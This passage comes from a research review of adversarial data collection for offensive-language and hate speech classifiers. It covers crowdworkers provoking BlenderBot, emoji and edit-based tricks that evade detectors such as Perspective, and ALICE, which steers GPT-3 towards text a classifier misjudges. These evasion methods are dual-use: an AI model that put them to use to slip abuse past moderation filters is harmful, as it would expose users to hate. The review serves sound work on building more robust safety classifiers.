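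At first, workers often swore at the chatbot, which did little to improve the classifier because existing classifiers already detected swearing. Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to recommend asking open-ended questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages themselves but drew more offensive replies from the chatbots. Practice also helped, as each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 15%, and each task a worker had already taken on raised them by about 4%.

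The table compares four classifiers by F1 on offensive messages. The last three are larger than the first and start from a model pre-trained on Reddit discussions.

| Classifier | Ordinary messages | Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier with context | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| New classifier, same training data | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
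| New classifier, chatbot data added, no context | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| New classifier, chatbot data added, with context | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

Changing the model while keeping the training data raised the best score on the older adversarial messages from 67.6, achieved by the classifier that read single messages, to 85.9. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the Reddit pre-training. The test may also have been easier for the new model, because workers had chosen those messages to fool a different model.

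Even so, the new model scored only 60.7 on chatbot conversations until it trained on some. Xu and colleagues conclude that the new data helped mainly because it was adversarial, since a classifier that read only the latest message did nearly as well as one with context. But that comparison tests only the effect of context. They did not collect ordinary chatbot conversations as a control, so the gain could also have come from adding 69,000 messages of the same kind as the test. Annotators' agreement on whether a message was offensive was also only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which limits how high any classifier can score.

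Xu and colleagues also attached the classifiers to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. When the classifier flagged either the user's message or the planned reply, BlenderBot changed the subject. People then judged its replies in 180 provocative conversations.

| Classifier attached to BlenderBot | Safe replies when provoked | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
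| Dinan and colleagues' | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| New, same training data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| New, chatbot data added | 94.4% | 0.3% |

The classifier trained on chatbot conversations blocked more offensive replies and interrupted ordinary chats less often, so a lower threshold cannot explain its advantage. It beat the second-best classifier by 13 of the 180 conversations. It still let some provocations through. For example, when a user asked BlenderBot whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot named the United States and said it hated living there.

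The advantage disappeared when the provocation was obvious. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) also tested replies to toxic Wikipedia comments, and about 98% of BlenderBot's replies were safe, whichever classifier was attached.

Developers still train on both datasets. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organisers translated them into seven languages and supplied them along with a third, larger dataset. The best entry, apparently a language model fine-tuned on this material, had an AUC of 0.965 on unsafe chatbot replies in eight languages, compared with 0.810 for a small version of Llama Guard 3. On replies that might break the customs or laws of a particular country, its AUC was 0.483, slightly worse than guessing, and Llama Guard's was 0.513. The annotators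 whom Xu and colleagues hired all lived in the United States, so their labels gave a classifier little information about what people elsewhere find offensive.

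## Hate speech collected in rounds: English, emoji and German

Dinan and colleagues hired crowdworkers, who wrote only offensive messages. Vidgen and colleagues trained annotators to look for both hate that a classifier missed and harmless text that it flagged. Other researchers later did the same for hate expressed in emoji and for German.

### Four rounds of English text

The first target model was RoBERTa, trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets, 22% of them hateful or toxic. Between September 2020 and January 2021, twenty annotators wrote another 41,255 texts. The researchers retrained the model after each of the first three rounds and, unlike Dinan and colleagues, kept the texts it had classified correctly.

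The instructions changed from round to round:

- **Round 1.** Annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model. About 65% of the texts were hateful.
- **Round 2.** The researchers handed out 22 prompts, each describing a known weakness of classifiers. Ten asked for hateful texts, such as abuse phrased as a question or in positive words. Twelve asked for harmless ones, such as swearing that insults nobody, or words with two meanings, as in "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood".
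- **Round 3.** Annotators looked for real hate on websites and wrote texts inspired by it. They had to make at least one substantial change to anything they found.
- **Round 4.** Each annotator concentrated on one target group, reading forums hostile to it and also looking for neutral discussions that might confuse the model.

From round two on, annotators produced half of the texts by changing an existing text as little as possible to reverse its label, for instance by replacing the name of a group with "the local council". They made these edits without seeing the model's predictions.

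In round one, a second annotator checked every text, and experts reviewed the 1,011 that the checkers marked as wrong. In later rounds, three to five people checked each newly written text that had fooled the model, and one person checked each edit. Agreement fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four, where 1 is perfect agreement. One likely reason is that indirect hate, which annotators often disagree about, rose from 15% of the hateful texts in round two to 29% in round four.

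The table shows how often the texts fooled the current target model.

| Round | Texts | Hateful texts that fooled the model | Harmless texts that fooled the model | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

The paper's prose swaps the hateful and harmless rates. Since 65% of round-one texts were hateful, only the order shown here produces the 54.7% total.

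The overall rate at which texts fooled the model halved, but after round two the improvement came entirely from harmless texts. Hateful texts fooled the model slightly more often in round four than in round two. The growing share of indirect hate explains some of this, since it fooled the models 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats. But even with round two's mix of hate, the rate for hateful texts in round four would have been about 29%, almost the same as in round two. Either the models had stopped improving on hateful text, or the annotators were getting better at fooling them just as fast.

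The sharp drop after round one is also hard to interpret. The later rates include the edits, and annotators might have fooled the model more often if they had seen its predictions while editing.

### The ban on templates and the held-out annotators

In round two, some annotators wrote many sentences of the form "[group] are [insult]" and changed only the group. They did this to cover more groups and to reuse a sentence that had already fooled the model. A classifier can learn such a pattern from a few examples, so more copies add little to its training, and copies in the test set inflate its score. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates from then on. They also told annotators to write more realistic texts, because some had produced odd sentences to follow their prompts.

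A more general problem was that each annotator had habits of wording and subject that a classifier could learn. The researchers noticed this when the classifier's performance "dropped substantially" on texts by annotators whose work they had removed from the training data, compared with a test where the same people had written both the training and test texts.

They therefore reported all results on test sets in which about half of the texts came from annotators who had written none of the training texts. Each round had between one and four such annotators. This makes the results more trustworthy than those from an ordinary random split, although a few people cannot represent everyone who writes hate online.

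### Most of the gain came from round two

The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes and over five training runs. The first four rows are the target models. To increase the influence of the new texts, the researchers gave the model five copies of each round-one text and a hundred of each round-two text.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
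|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Over the whole project, F1 on the round-four test rose from 60.9 to 76.0, and 14 of those 15 points came from training on the round-two texts. Training on the round-one texts had made no difference on that test and had lowered F1 on the round-three test. Texts that people wrote freely to fool one model evidently did little to help it classify what annotators wrote later.

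The last row is the most surprising. A model trained on about 8,000 texts from round two, with none of the older data, did about as well on the later rounds as models trained on around half a million texts. The older datasets therefore added very little to performance on this kind of text.

Round two introduced the prompts, the label-changing edits and equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Because these three changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. A model trained on single copies of the same texts scored 71.6 on the round-four test, so the hundred copies account for about 3 of the 14 points.

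The fourth and final round of collection had no visible benefit. When every text appeared once in the training data, adding the round-four texts changed F1 on the round-four test from 73.9 to 72.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model trained only on round four scored 69.6 on the same test, lower than the model trained only on round two.

None of these comparisons includes an ordinary dataset of equal size. The new data was labelled more carefully than much of the older data, followed a single definition of hate and included far more harmless texts that mention the target groups. Annotators could have produced data with all these qualities without trying to fool a model. Training on the ordinary messages that Dinan and colleagues collected had fixed most of the weaknesses exposed in their first round.

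### Results on HateCheck, Reddit posts and newer models

Accuracy on HateCheck, the suite of short tests, rose from 60% for the first target model to about 95% for the last. The second model correctly classified 91% of hateful texts but only 67% of harmless ones, which was worse than the first model did on harmless texts. Its new training texts were mostly hateful, which probably made it flag harmless texts too often. The last model correctly classified 95% of hateful texts and 93% of harmless ones.

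This result is less impressive than it looks because the model had been trained on the kinds of sentence that appear in the test. The prompts in round two described many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, including spaced-out words, swearing without abuse, negated insults and replies that quote hate to condemn it. Two members of the team, Vidgen and Waseem, had also helped to write HateCheck. Only 21 of the annotators' texts matched a HateCheck text after the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, so copying is not the problem.

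Independent tests support this doubt. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, trained DistilBERT on the English rounds and tested it on other datasets. It transferred well only to HateCheck, where it reached an F1 of 0.845, compared with 0.273 and 0.334 for versions trained on two collections of social media posts. The researchers point out that people wrote both HateCheck and the English rounds to probe classifiers.

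*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the four models released from the English project on harder material, 3,000 real Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Their F1 scores, averaged over both classes and all six years, were 0.598, 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592, in the order of the rounds. These are probably the four target models. If so, the first had never trained on adversarial text, and training on it did not help the other three here. GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 0.708.

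Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced a word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling", keeping the meaning the same. The first model classified the two versions differently for 3.5% of the sentences and the later models for 5.0% to 6.5%, a difference of only five to ten sentences. These results are little evidence of how the models handle deliberately disguised hate speech, but they make it doubtful that success against annotators carries over to everyday posts.

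The English texts are still moderately difficult for new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an F1 of 0.897 on the test set when given the project's definition of hate but no training on its texts, while DistilBERT reached 0.803 after training on the rounds. Paschalides and colleagues caution that the other models may have seen these public datasets during training. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per thousand texts on HateCheck, which matters to a website that has to check millions of posts.

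While preparing the data, they found that some originals and their edits were split between the training set and the official test set. They removed 14.7% of the training texts to keep related texts together. The overlap did not necessarily inflate earlier scores. An edit has the opposite label from its original, so a classifier that had memorised the original might well get the edit wrong.

### Hate written in emoji

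The English rounds contained few emoji. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) began *Hatemoji* by testing how badly this affected classifiers. They spent two weeks searching Twitter for combinations of emoji and words that might be hateful, sorted 3,295 tweets into types, and wrote a test suite of 3,930 short texts about six groups.

The suite has seven kinds of hateful text. In some, an emoji replaces a threatening verb, the name of a group, an insulting description, or two of these at once. In others, a disgusted face follows a neutral sentence such as "My new manager is [group]", a cheerful emoji follows an openly hateful sentence, or an emoji replaces letters inside a word. Matching texts change the group, reverse the sentiment or replace the emoji with words. Three annotators checked every text, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

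Replacing the name of a group with an emoji was especially effective at evading detection. Perspective recognised 98% of these hateful statements when the group was named in words, but 14% when an emoji replaced the name. The starting model, a DeBERTa classifier trained on the older datasets and all four English rounds, recognised 33% of the emoji versions. When emoji replaced both the group and the verb or insult, Perspective recognised none of the 288 texts and the DeBERTa model recognised 3%.

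The team then ran three one-week rounds in which ten annotators wrote texts with at least one emoji. Two other annotators checked each text, and the writers then edited it to change its label, either by replacing an emoji or by changing the words around it. This produced 5,912 texts. Half of them were edits, and half of the full set was hateful. When choosing each new target model, the researchers gave half of the weight to the latest round and half to all earlier rounds combined, so that they would not select a model that had improved on emoji but become worse at handling words.

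The table gives F1 on test texts from the emoji rounds and from the earlier English rounds, followed by accuracy on the emoji test suite.

| Training | Emoji texts, F1 | Earlier texts, F1 | Test suite, hateful | Test suite, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 0.490 | 0.847 | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| After one round | 0.769 | 0.837 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.762 | 0.842 | 87.6% | 84.9% |
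| After three rounds | 0.755 | 0.844 | 89.6% | 82.0% |

One round of about 2,000 texts produced the entire gain, with almost no loss on text without emoji. It also made the model harder to fool. Annotators fooled the starting model with more than 60% of their newly written texts, but that rate fell by 24 percentage points for the next model and by only one more point for the third. The emoji test set has only 593 texts, so the differences between the three retrained models could be due to chance.

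The quick gain makes sense because the starting model mainly lacked training examples with emoji. Any 2,000 correctly labelled emoji texts might have taught it what the symbols mean, whether or not they had fooled a model. Kirk and colleagues did not collect ordinary emoji texts for comparison.

After the first two rounds, the models correctly classified only 45% and 43% of sentences like "My new manager is [group]" as harmless when no emoji followed, compared with 35% for Perspective. They had learned that a disgusted face makes such a sentence hateful, but still tended to treat the mention of the group as hateful on its own. They did better when an emoji reversed the meaning. Accuracy on sentences where a friendly emoji replaced a threatening one rose from 42% before the emoji rounds to between 73% and 77% afterwards.

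### Four ways to collect German examples

Annotators eventually run out of ideas, and much of what they write fails to fool the model. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to relieve both problems while building GAHD, a German adversarial dataset of 10,996 texts. Their target model was a German language model with 335 million parameters, first trained on about 5,200 tweets and news comments. They changed the method of collection in each round:

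1. **Free writing.** Seven annotators tried to fool the model in whatever way they liked. They succeeded with 41.3% of their texts.
2. **Translation.** A program translated the English texts by Vidgen and colleagues into German and kept those that the target model got wrong. Annotators checked whether each translation made sense and had the right label, and could write new texts that it inspired. They accepted 3,996 translations, three quarters of them hateful.
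3. **Newspaper sentences.** The target model classified a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hateful. Since newspapers rarely print hate speech, nearly all of these had to be mistakes. Annotators checked 3,227 sentences, starting with those the model was most confident about, and only 48 turned out to be hateful.
4. **Label-changing edits.** Nine annotators each received about 300 texts from earlier rounds that the model had got wrong or was unsure about, and rewrote them to reverse the label.

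The first round also exposed gaps in the definition of hate. Annotators disagreed about whether migrants from countries such as France or the United States counted as a protected group, and about texts that quoted hate without revealing the writer's opinion. The researchers limited protection to migrant groups with a history of discrimination in German-speaking countries and asked writers to hint at their attitude to anything they quoted. An expert then corrected the first round's labels to match.

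Each method produced different flaws. Some translations kept English slurs, which the researchers accepted because German speakers use them too. Other texts were fragments, such as one that means "She Christmas month". The researchers kept these as harmless, reasoning that a text without a clear meaning cannot be hate speech.

F1 on GAHD's test set, averaged over the two classes, rose from 0.623 before the new data to 0.822 after all four rounds. Perspective scored 0.610, and GPT-4, given five labeled examples, scored 0.833.

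The size of the rise partly reflects how the team built the test set. About two thirds of GAHD is translations and newspaper sentences included because an earlier version of the classifier had got them wrong, so the starting model was likely to do badly on them. The researchers also split the texts at random, so the same annotators could have written both training and test texts.

F1 rose by a similar amount on the German version of HateCheck. This is better evidence because nobody chose its texts to defeat this model, although the translated texts come from the English project whose prompts resembled HateCheck. Performance on the original tweets and news comments fell slightly.

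### Eight hundred texts from each round

To compare the methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 randomly chosen training texts from each round to the original training data, one round at a time. They also tried 800 texts drawn from all four rounds together. They repeated each experiment ten times with different samples. The table shows accuracy on parts of the German HateCheck before any GAHD texts were added, and the change in percentage points after adding them.

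| Test | Before | Free writing | Translation | News | Edits | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 35.7% | +46.4 | −31.4 | +45.0 | +57.9 | +55.0 |
| Harmless: positive mention of a group | 24.3% | +29.0 | −23.3 | +34.3 | +57.1 | +55.2 |
| Harmless: hate quoted to condemn it | 29.0% | +13.5 | +3.2 | +25.8 | +36.8 | +52.9 |
| Hateful: indirect insult | 74.5% | −3.4 | +23.4 | −31.0 | −30.3 | +3.4 |
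| Hateful: direct threat | 93.6% | −7.9 | +5.7 | −27.1 | −37.9 | −7.1 |
| All tests | 76.8% | +2.8 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +1.3 | +9.8 |

The starting classifier relied heavily on the names of groups. It wrongly flagged as hateful almost two thirds of the neutral sentences that named a group, and three quarters of the positive ones. Training on the full dataset raised accuracy on the neutral sentences to 94%, which was the largest improvement on any test in the suite.

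Used alone, most of the methods reduced one kind of error but increased another. The translations were mostly hateful, and after training on them the classifier got only about 4% of neutral mentions right. The newspaper sentences were nearly all harmless and had the opposite effect, making the classifier miss more threats and indirect insults. The edits had a similar effect. Much of this could be equivalent to moving the classifier's decision threshold.

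The mixed sample did much better than a change of threshold would explain. It raised accuracy on harmless mentions about as much as the edits did, but it lowered accuracy on direct threats by only 7 points, compared with 38 for the edits. The balance of labels does not fully explain this advantage either. Free writing contained 46% hateful texts, close to the 42% in the whole dataset, yet it raised overall accuracy by only 2.8 points, so the variety of sources also seems to have helped.

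The full training set of 7,701 texts raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points, and training on only the 800 mixed texts achieved four fifths of that gain. HateCheck's sentences are short and simple, so this result may reflect the test more than the amount of data a working classifier needs. A developer with a small budget still has reason to collect a few hundred texts in several ways before collecting thousands in one way.

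The experiment compares adversarial methods only with one another, so it leaves open how well 800 ordinary texts of equal variety would have done.

### Labour, pay and welfare

All three teams hired annotators directly and trained them.

| | English | Emoji | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 20 | 10, and an expert | 7, and 2 more for the last round |
| Texts | 41,255 | 5,912 | 10,996 |
| Time | 4 months | 3 weeks | 4 months |
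| Hourly pay | £16 | £16 (expert £20) | Over 30 Swiss francs |

The English project paid about 50% more than the local living wage. Ten people worked flexible hours for twelve weeks, and ten more joined for the last four, for a total of up to 160 person-weeks. They averaged at least 260 texts per person per week, compared with about 200 for the emoji annotators.

The German team was much faster. Its seven original annotators worked 30 hours each, 210 hours in total, and got through about 50 texts an hour, or slightly fewer if the two late recruits' extra time is counted. Wages for those 210 hours would have been a little over 6,300 francs, less than one franc per text. The work went faster mainly because two thirds of the texts were translations, which annotators only had to check. They also checked most texts only once, whereas up to five people checked some of the English ones. But the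 translations were cheap only because Vidgen and colleagues had already paid people to write the originals, and a team working on a new kind of abuse would have nothing to translate.

Besides wages, a team needs a website that can return the model's prediction within moments, experts to settle disputed labels and enough computing power to retrain between rounds. Training one English target model took up to a day on eight graphics processors, while the German model took about 40 minutes on one.

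The work also requires people to read and invent abuse for weeks. *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024), a report on the project to the Swiss communications regulator, gives the psychological effect of constant exposure as one reason not to filter hate speech by hand. Annotators face the same exposure. Online abuse had personally targeted 55% of the English annotators and seven of the eleven people on the emoji project.

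Kirk and colleagues provided briefings, regular check-ins and access to mental health support. Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on annotators' wellbeing and held a short meeting every working day. The German team gave feedback in online meetings and a group chat, but its ethics statement covers copyright and misuse, not the annotators' welfare. None of the papers reports how the work affected the annotators. Checking newspaper sentences, nearly all of them harmless, was presumably less distressing than reading hostile forums for inspiration, as annotators did in the later English rounds.

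### Small teams

Annotators are expensive to train and support, so teams tend to be small and have a narrow range of experience. Of the annotators for the English dataset, 60% were British, 70% were white and 70% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Eight of the eleven people on the emoji project were under 30. All the annotators for the German dataset studied or worked at a university, and the researchers recruited them in only one of the three countries whose hate speech the dataset is meant to cover.

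This affects what the texts contain and how people label them. Annotators can only disguise abuse in ways they know or can find, and they may not recognise a stereotype from another country. Kirk and colleagues also warn that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write simple or unrealistic texts. Of the three projects, only the English one reports keeping some annotators out of the training data, so the emoji and German scores may overstate how well those classifiers handle other writers.

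Translation and newspaper searches make a dataset more varied without requiring more annotators. Language models could do the same by suggesting texts for annotators to accept, change or reject. Goldzycher and colleagues cite research on question answering in which such suggestions helped annotators work faster and fool the model more often. They recommend trying this for hate speech, and also having language models propose edits that change a text's label, but they did not try either themselves.

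## Label-changing edits and examples written by language models

Label-changing edits are meant to stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, especially the rule that a text naming a certain group is hateful. Researchers call a set of texts paired with such edits a contrast set. In the German experiment, training on these edits made a classifier much better at recognising harmless mentions of a group but much worse at catching threats.

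Classifiers learn to flag mentions of certain groups as toxic because this rule often works on their training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a collection of social media posts in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A program that flagged every such mention would rarely be wrong, even if it ignored the rest of the post.

### How one pair changes the word weights

Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a text to get z, and converts z to a hatefulness score with 1 / (1 + e^−z). All the weights start at 0, so every text scores 0.5. At each training step, the weight of every word in a hateful text increases by 2 × (1 − score), and the weight of every word in a harmless text decreases by 2 × score. Suppose the training set contains "immigrants are awful", labelled hateful, and "trains are late", labelled harmless.

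After one step, "immigrants" and "awful" each have a weight of 1. "Are" stays at 0 because it gains 1 from the first text and loses 1 from the second. Because "immigrants" and "awful" always appear together, the classifier cannot learn which one made the text hateful, so it gives the harmless sentence "immigrants are voting" a score of 0.73.

If the label-changing edit "immigrants are wonderful" replaces "trains are late", the word "immigrants" gains 1 from the hateful text and loses 1 from the harmless one, so its weight stays at 0. The changes also cancel at every later step, because the scores of the two texts always add up to 1. Only the words that differ between the texts acquire weight.

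The choice of edit affects which words the classifier gives weight to. "Mondays are awful" is also a minimal edit that makes the text harmless, but it leaves the weight of "awful" at 0, so all the weight goes to "immigrants". The table shows the result after two steps.

| Harmless training text | Weight of "immigrants" | Weight of "awful" | Score of "immigrants are voting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trains are late" | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
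| "immigrants are wonderful" | 0 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| "Mondays are awful" | 1.54 | 0 | 0.82 |

Perturbations have the opposite purpose. They keep the label, which teaches a classifier to ignore the change. *PEACE 2.0* (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026) offers several for indirect hate, such as replacing adjectives with synonyms or translating a text into another language and back. Such perturbations don't remove the shortcut and may strengthen it. If the toy training set also contains "immigrants are awfull", labelled hateful, both hateful texts raise the weight of "immigrants", which reaches 2 after one step, while each spelling of "awful" reaches only 1.

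### Rewriting sexist tweets

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested label-changing edits for sexism detection. They used tweets from earlier datasets, new tweets containing the title phrase (the phrase itself was removed), and statements from psychological questionnaires about attitudes to women and men. The earlier tweets contained an obvious shortcut, since a program that flagged every tweet with a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress" reached an F1 of 0.73, averaged over the two classes.

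Five crowdworkers first labelled each text. Others then edited the sexist texts, changing as little as possible to make them non-sexist but still coherent. For example, they could change "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or by replacing "smart" with "tall". They produced about 2,250 edits of 1,303 texts, at 20 cents per edit. The researchers discarded the 2.3% of edits that crowdworkers judged still sexist. Each label cost 6 cents, so if each edit also needed five labels, checking an edit cost 30 cents, more than the 20 cents for writing it.

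The researchers replaced half the non-sexist training texts with the edits. This kept the training set's size and label balance the same, so any gain had to come from the content of the edits.

A logistic regression trained on the earlier tweets had an F1 of about 0.90 on ordinary test tweets. Its F1 fell below 0.70 when edits replaced all the non-sexist test tweets. Classifiers trained on edits did not show this drop and did at least as well on ordinary tweets. They also recognised more of the original sexist tweets, so they had not merely learned to spot edits. The benefit on less familiar text was small. For BERT trained on texts from all the sources, adding edits to its training data raised F1 on the questionnaire statements from 0.60 to 0.63.

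Training on edits made the logistic regression rely less on some irrelevant words but more on gendered ones. Without edits, one of the strongest signs of sexism was "rt", which marks a retweet, with a weight of 2.89. One of the strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet was "Kat", the name of a woman on television who had attracted many non-sexist insults. After training on edits, neither word was among the five strongest for its class. But the weight of "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80, while "women" joined the five strongest signs of sexism at 3.19. The strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet were now "people", "kid" and "person". This suggests that crowdworkers often replaced a gendered word with a neutral one, which has the same effect as "Mondays are awful" in the toy model.

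### More false alarms on harmless mentions

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training makes classifiers flag harmless texts that mention gender or a protected group. They used the crowdworkers' edits for sexism and the edits from the English project by Vidgen and colleagues for hate speech. Edits made up a quarter of the training texts for sexism and about half for hate speech. The test texts were HateCheck and other datasets' tweets containing a gendered word or a group name, with no edits among them.

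The table gives the error rates for BERT.

| Test texts | Harmless texts flagged, without edits | With edits | Sexist or hateful texts missed, without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck texts about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

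Training on edits reduced the number of missed texts in every test, but in three of the four it also caused more false alarms. A lower threshold would have a similar effect. Adding the two error rates together can distinguish a better classifier from a lower threshold, since random guessing gives a total of 100% at any threshold. On the tweets, the total fell from 80% to 70% for sexism and to 67% for hate speech, so the edits did help. On the HateCheck texts about women, it went from 89% to 90%, as the classifier flagged more hateful and non-hateful texts but was no better at telling them apart.

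The extra false alarms on sexism are surprising because every edit in that training set was labelled non-sexist. They may have occurred because, as in the toy model, edits that remove a gendered word make that word a better sign of sexism. The balance of labels may also have contributed, since sexist texts made up 44% of the training data without edits and 50% with them.

BERT did much better on HateCheck as a whole, making fewer errors of both kinds. Sen and colleagues found that it had learned to recognise warm statements about minorities as harmless. They point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed an emotional word, such as "awful" to "wonderful". The prompts in the English project also resembled HateCheck's tests. But when a logistic regression was trained on the same edits, its false alarm rate on HateCheck rose from 45% to 50%.

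To compare types of edit, the researchers also trained some classifiers on edits that changed a group name or gendered word, some on other edits, such as added negations, and some on an equal mixture of the two. Classifiers trained on edits to group names and gendered words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, those trained on the mixture produced fewer false alarms without a lower F1. The ranking was less clear on the tweets.

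### Edits by people and by language models

Language models can produce edits faster than crowdworkers. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those from three models: Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to make small changes to sentences; Flan-T5, an open instruction-following model; and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on three other sexism datasets, four other hate speech datasets and HateCheck.

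For hate speech, RoBERTa did best on these tests after training on human edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. ChatGPT's edits were the most useful of the machine edits, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. However, human edits lowered performance on test texts from the same source as the training data.

The main problem with machine edits was that many did not change the label. For example, Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is equally a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits by each model for each task. ChatGPT failed to change the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Across all three models, the failure rates were 57% and 70%, so the other two must have averaged about 80%.

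ChatGPT also refused some requests to make a harmless text hateful. The researchers filtered out refusals but missed some, which entered the training set labelled as hate speech. One was a polite message about the importance of respect and kindness.

The models also changed too much or too little text. In hate speech edits, people changed about 7 words or punctuation marks on average, ChatGPT 15, Flan-T5 3 and Polyjuice 2. Small changes often leave the hate in place, while large ones make the pair less useful because fewer words appear in both texts and cancel out. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier for a classifier to learn than human ones, and Sen and colleagues suspect these edits were too easy to help it with unfamiliar text. Both crowdworkers and ChatGPT often deleted gendered words, which supports the explanation for the false alarms on sexism.

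Better instructions might help. *SALAD* (2025) describes a prompt with a list of the words most likely to decide the label and an instruction to change only those. But even with recent models, the benefits vary by task. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), machine edits generally made classifiers more robust on one task but less robust on English texts when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

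### Steering a language model with a classifier

A language model can also write new texts, and a classifier can steer it towards texts that the classifier gets wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues used this method for part of ToxiGen. They began with 20 to 50 example sentences for each group and label. The harmless ones came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. Each prompt listed five examples about the same group and ended with an empty list item, which GPT-3 filled with a similar sentence.

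This produces plenty of text, but not necessarily text that fools a classifier. The researchers therefore developed ALICE, which affects each choice of the next token. For every candidate token w, it calculates

> λ₁ × log p(w | text so far) + λ₂ × log q(text so far, followed by w)

Here p is the probability GPT-3 gives to the token, and q is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, which is "harmless" after a toxic prompt and "toxic" after a harmless one. The researchers set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5, which ranks the tokens by p × q. Suppose that after a toxic prompt, GPT-3 gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4 and "relaxed" 0.2, and the classifier gives the resulting texts 0.1 and 0.6 probabilities of being harmless. The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so "relaxed" ranks higher. ALICE keeps the ten best unfinished sentences at each step.

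The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. In a human-checked sample, it misclassified 59% of the toxic statements written with ALICE and 27% of those that GPT-3 wrote without steering. However, only 14,174 of ToxiGen's statements, about 5%, came from ALICE. The rest are machine-written texts that were not selected for difficulty.

To measure the benefit for training, Hartvigsen and colleagues took equal numbers of steered and unsteered statements. The table gives HateBERT's AUC before and after training on them. "Both" combines the two sets, so it is twice as large as either.

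| Test texts | Before | Steered | Unsteered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| English rounds by Vidgen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training on both sets improved HateBERT by 0.07 to 0.19 on all three collections of human writing, and a RoBERTa classifier by 0.05 to 0.09. These are useful gains from text that cost little to produce, but they are much smaller than the 0.39 gain on ToxiGen's own test set. Much of what HateBERT learned evidently applies only to statements that GPT-3 writes from these prompts.

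Steering made little difference. On human writing, steered statements did better than unsteered ones in four of six comparisons across the two classifiers, by at most 0.03, and worse in the other two, by up to 0.05. Doubling the number of statements usually helped more. The experiment did not include an equal number of human-written training texts, so it does not show how many generated statements would match the benefit of one human-written text.

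### Indirect hate and the "hard" examples

*Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully* (Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata, 2023) adapted ALICE to implicit (indirect) hate. The target model was a HateBERT classifier that sorts texts into harmless, explicitly hateful and implicitly hateful. Only 866 of its roughly 20,000 training texts were implicitly hateful, and its F1 was 0.53 on that class and 0.83 on explicit hate.

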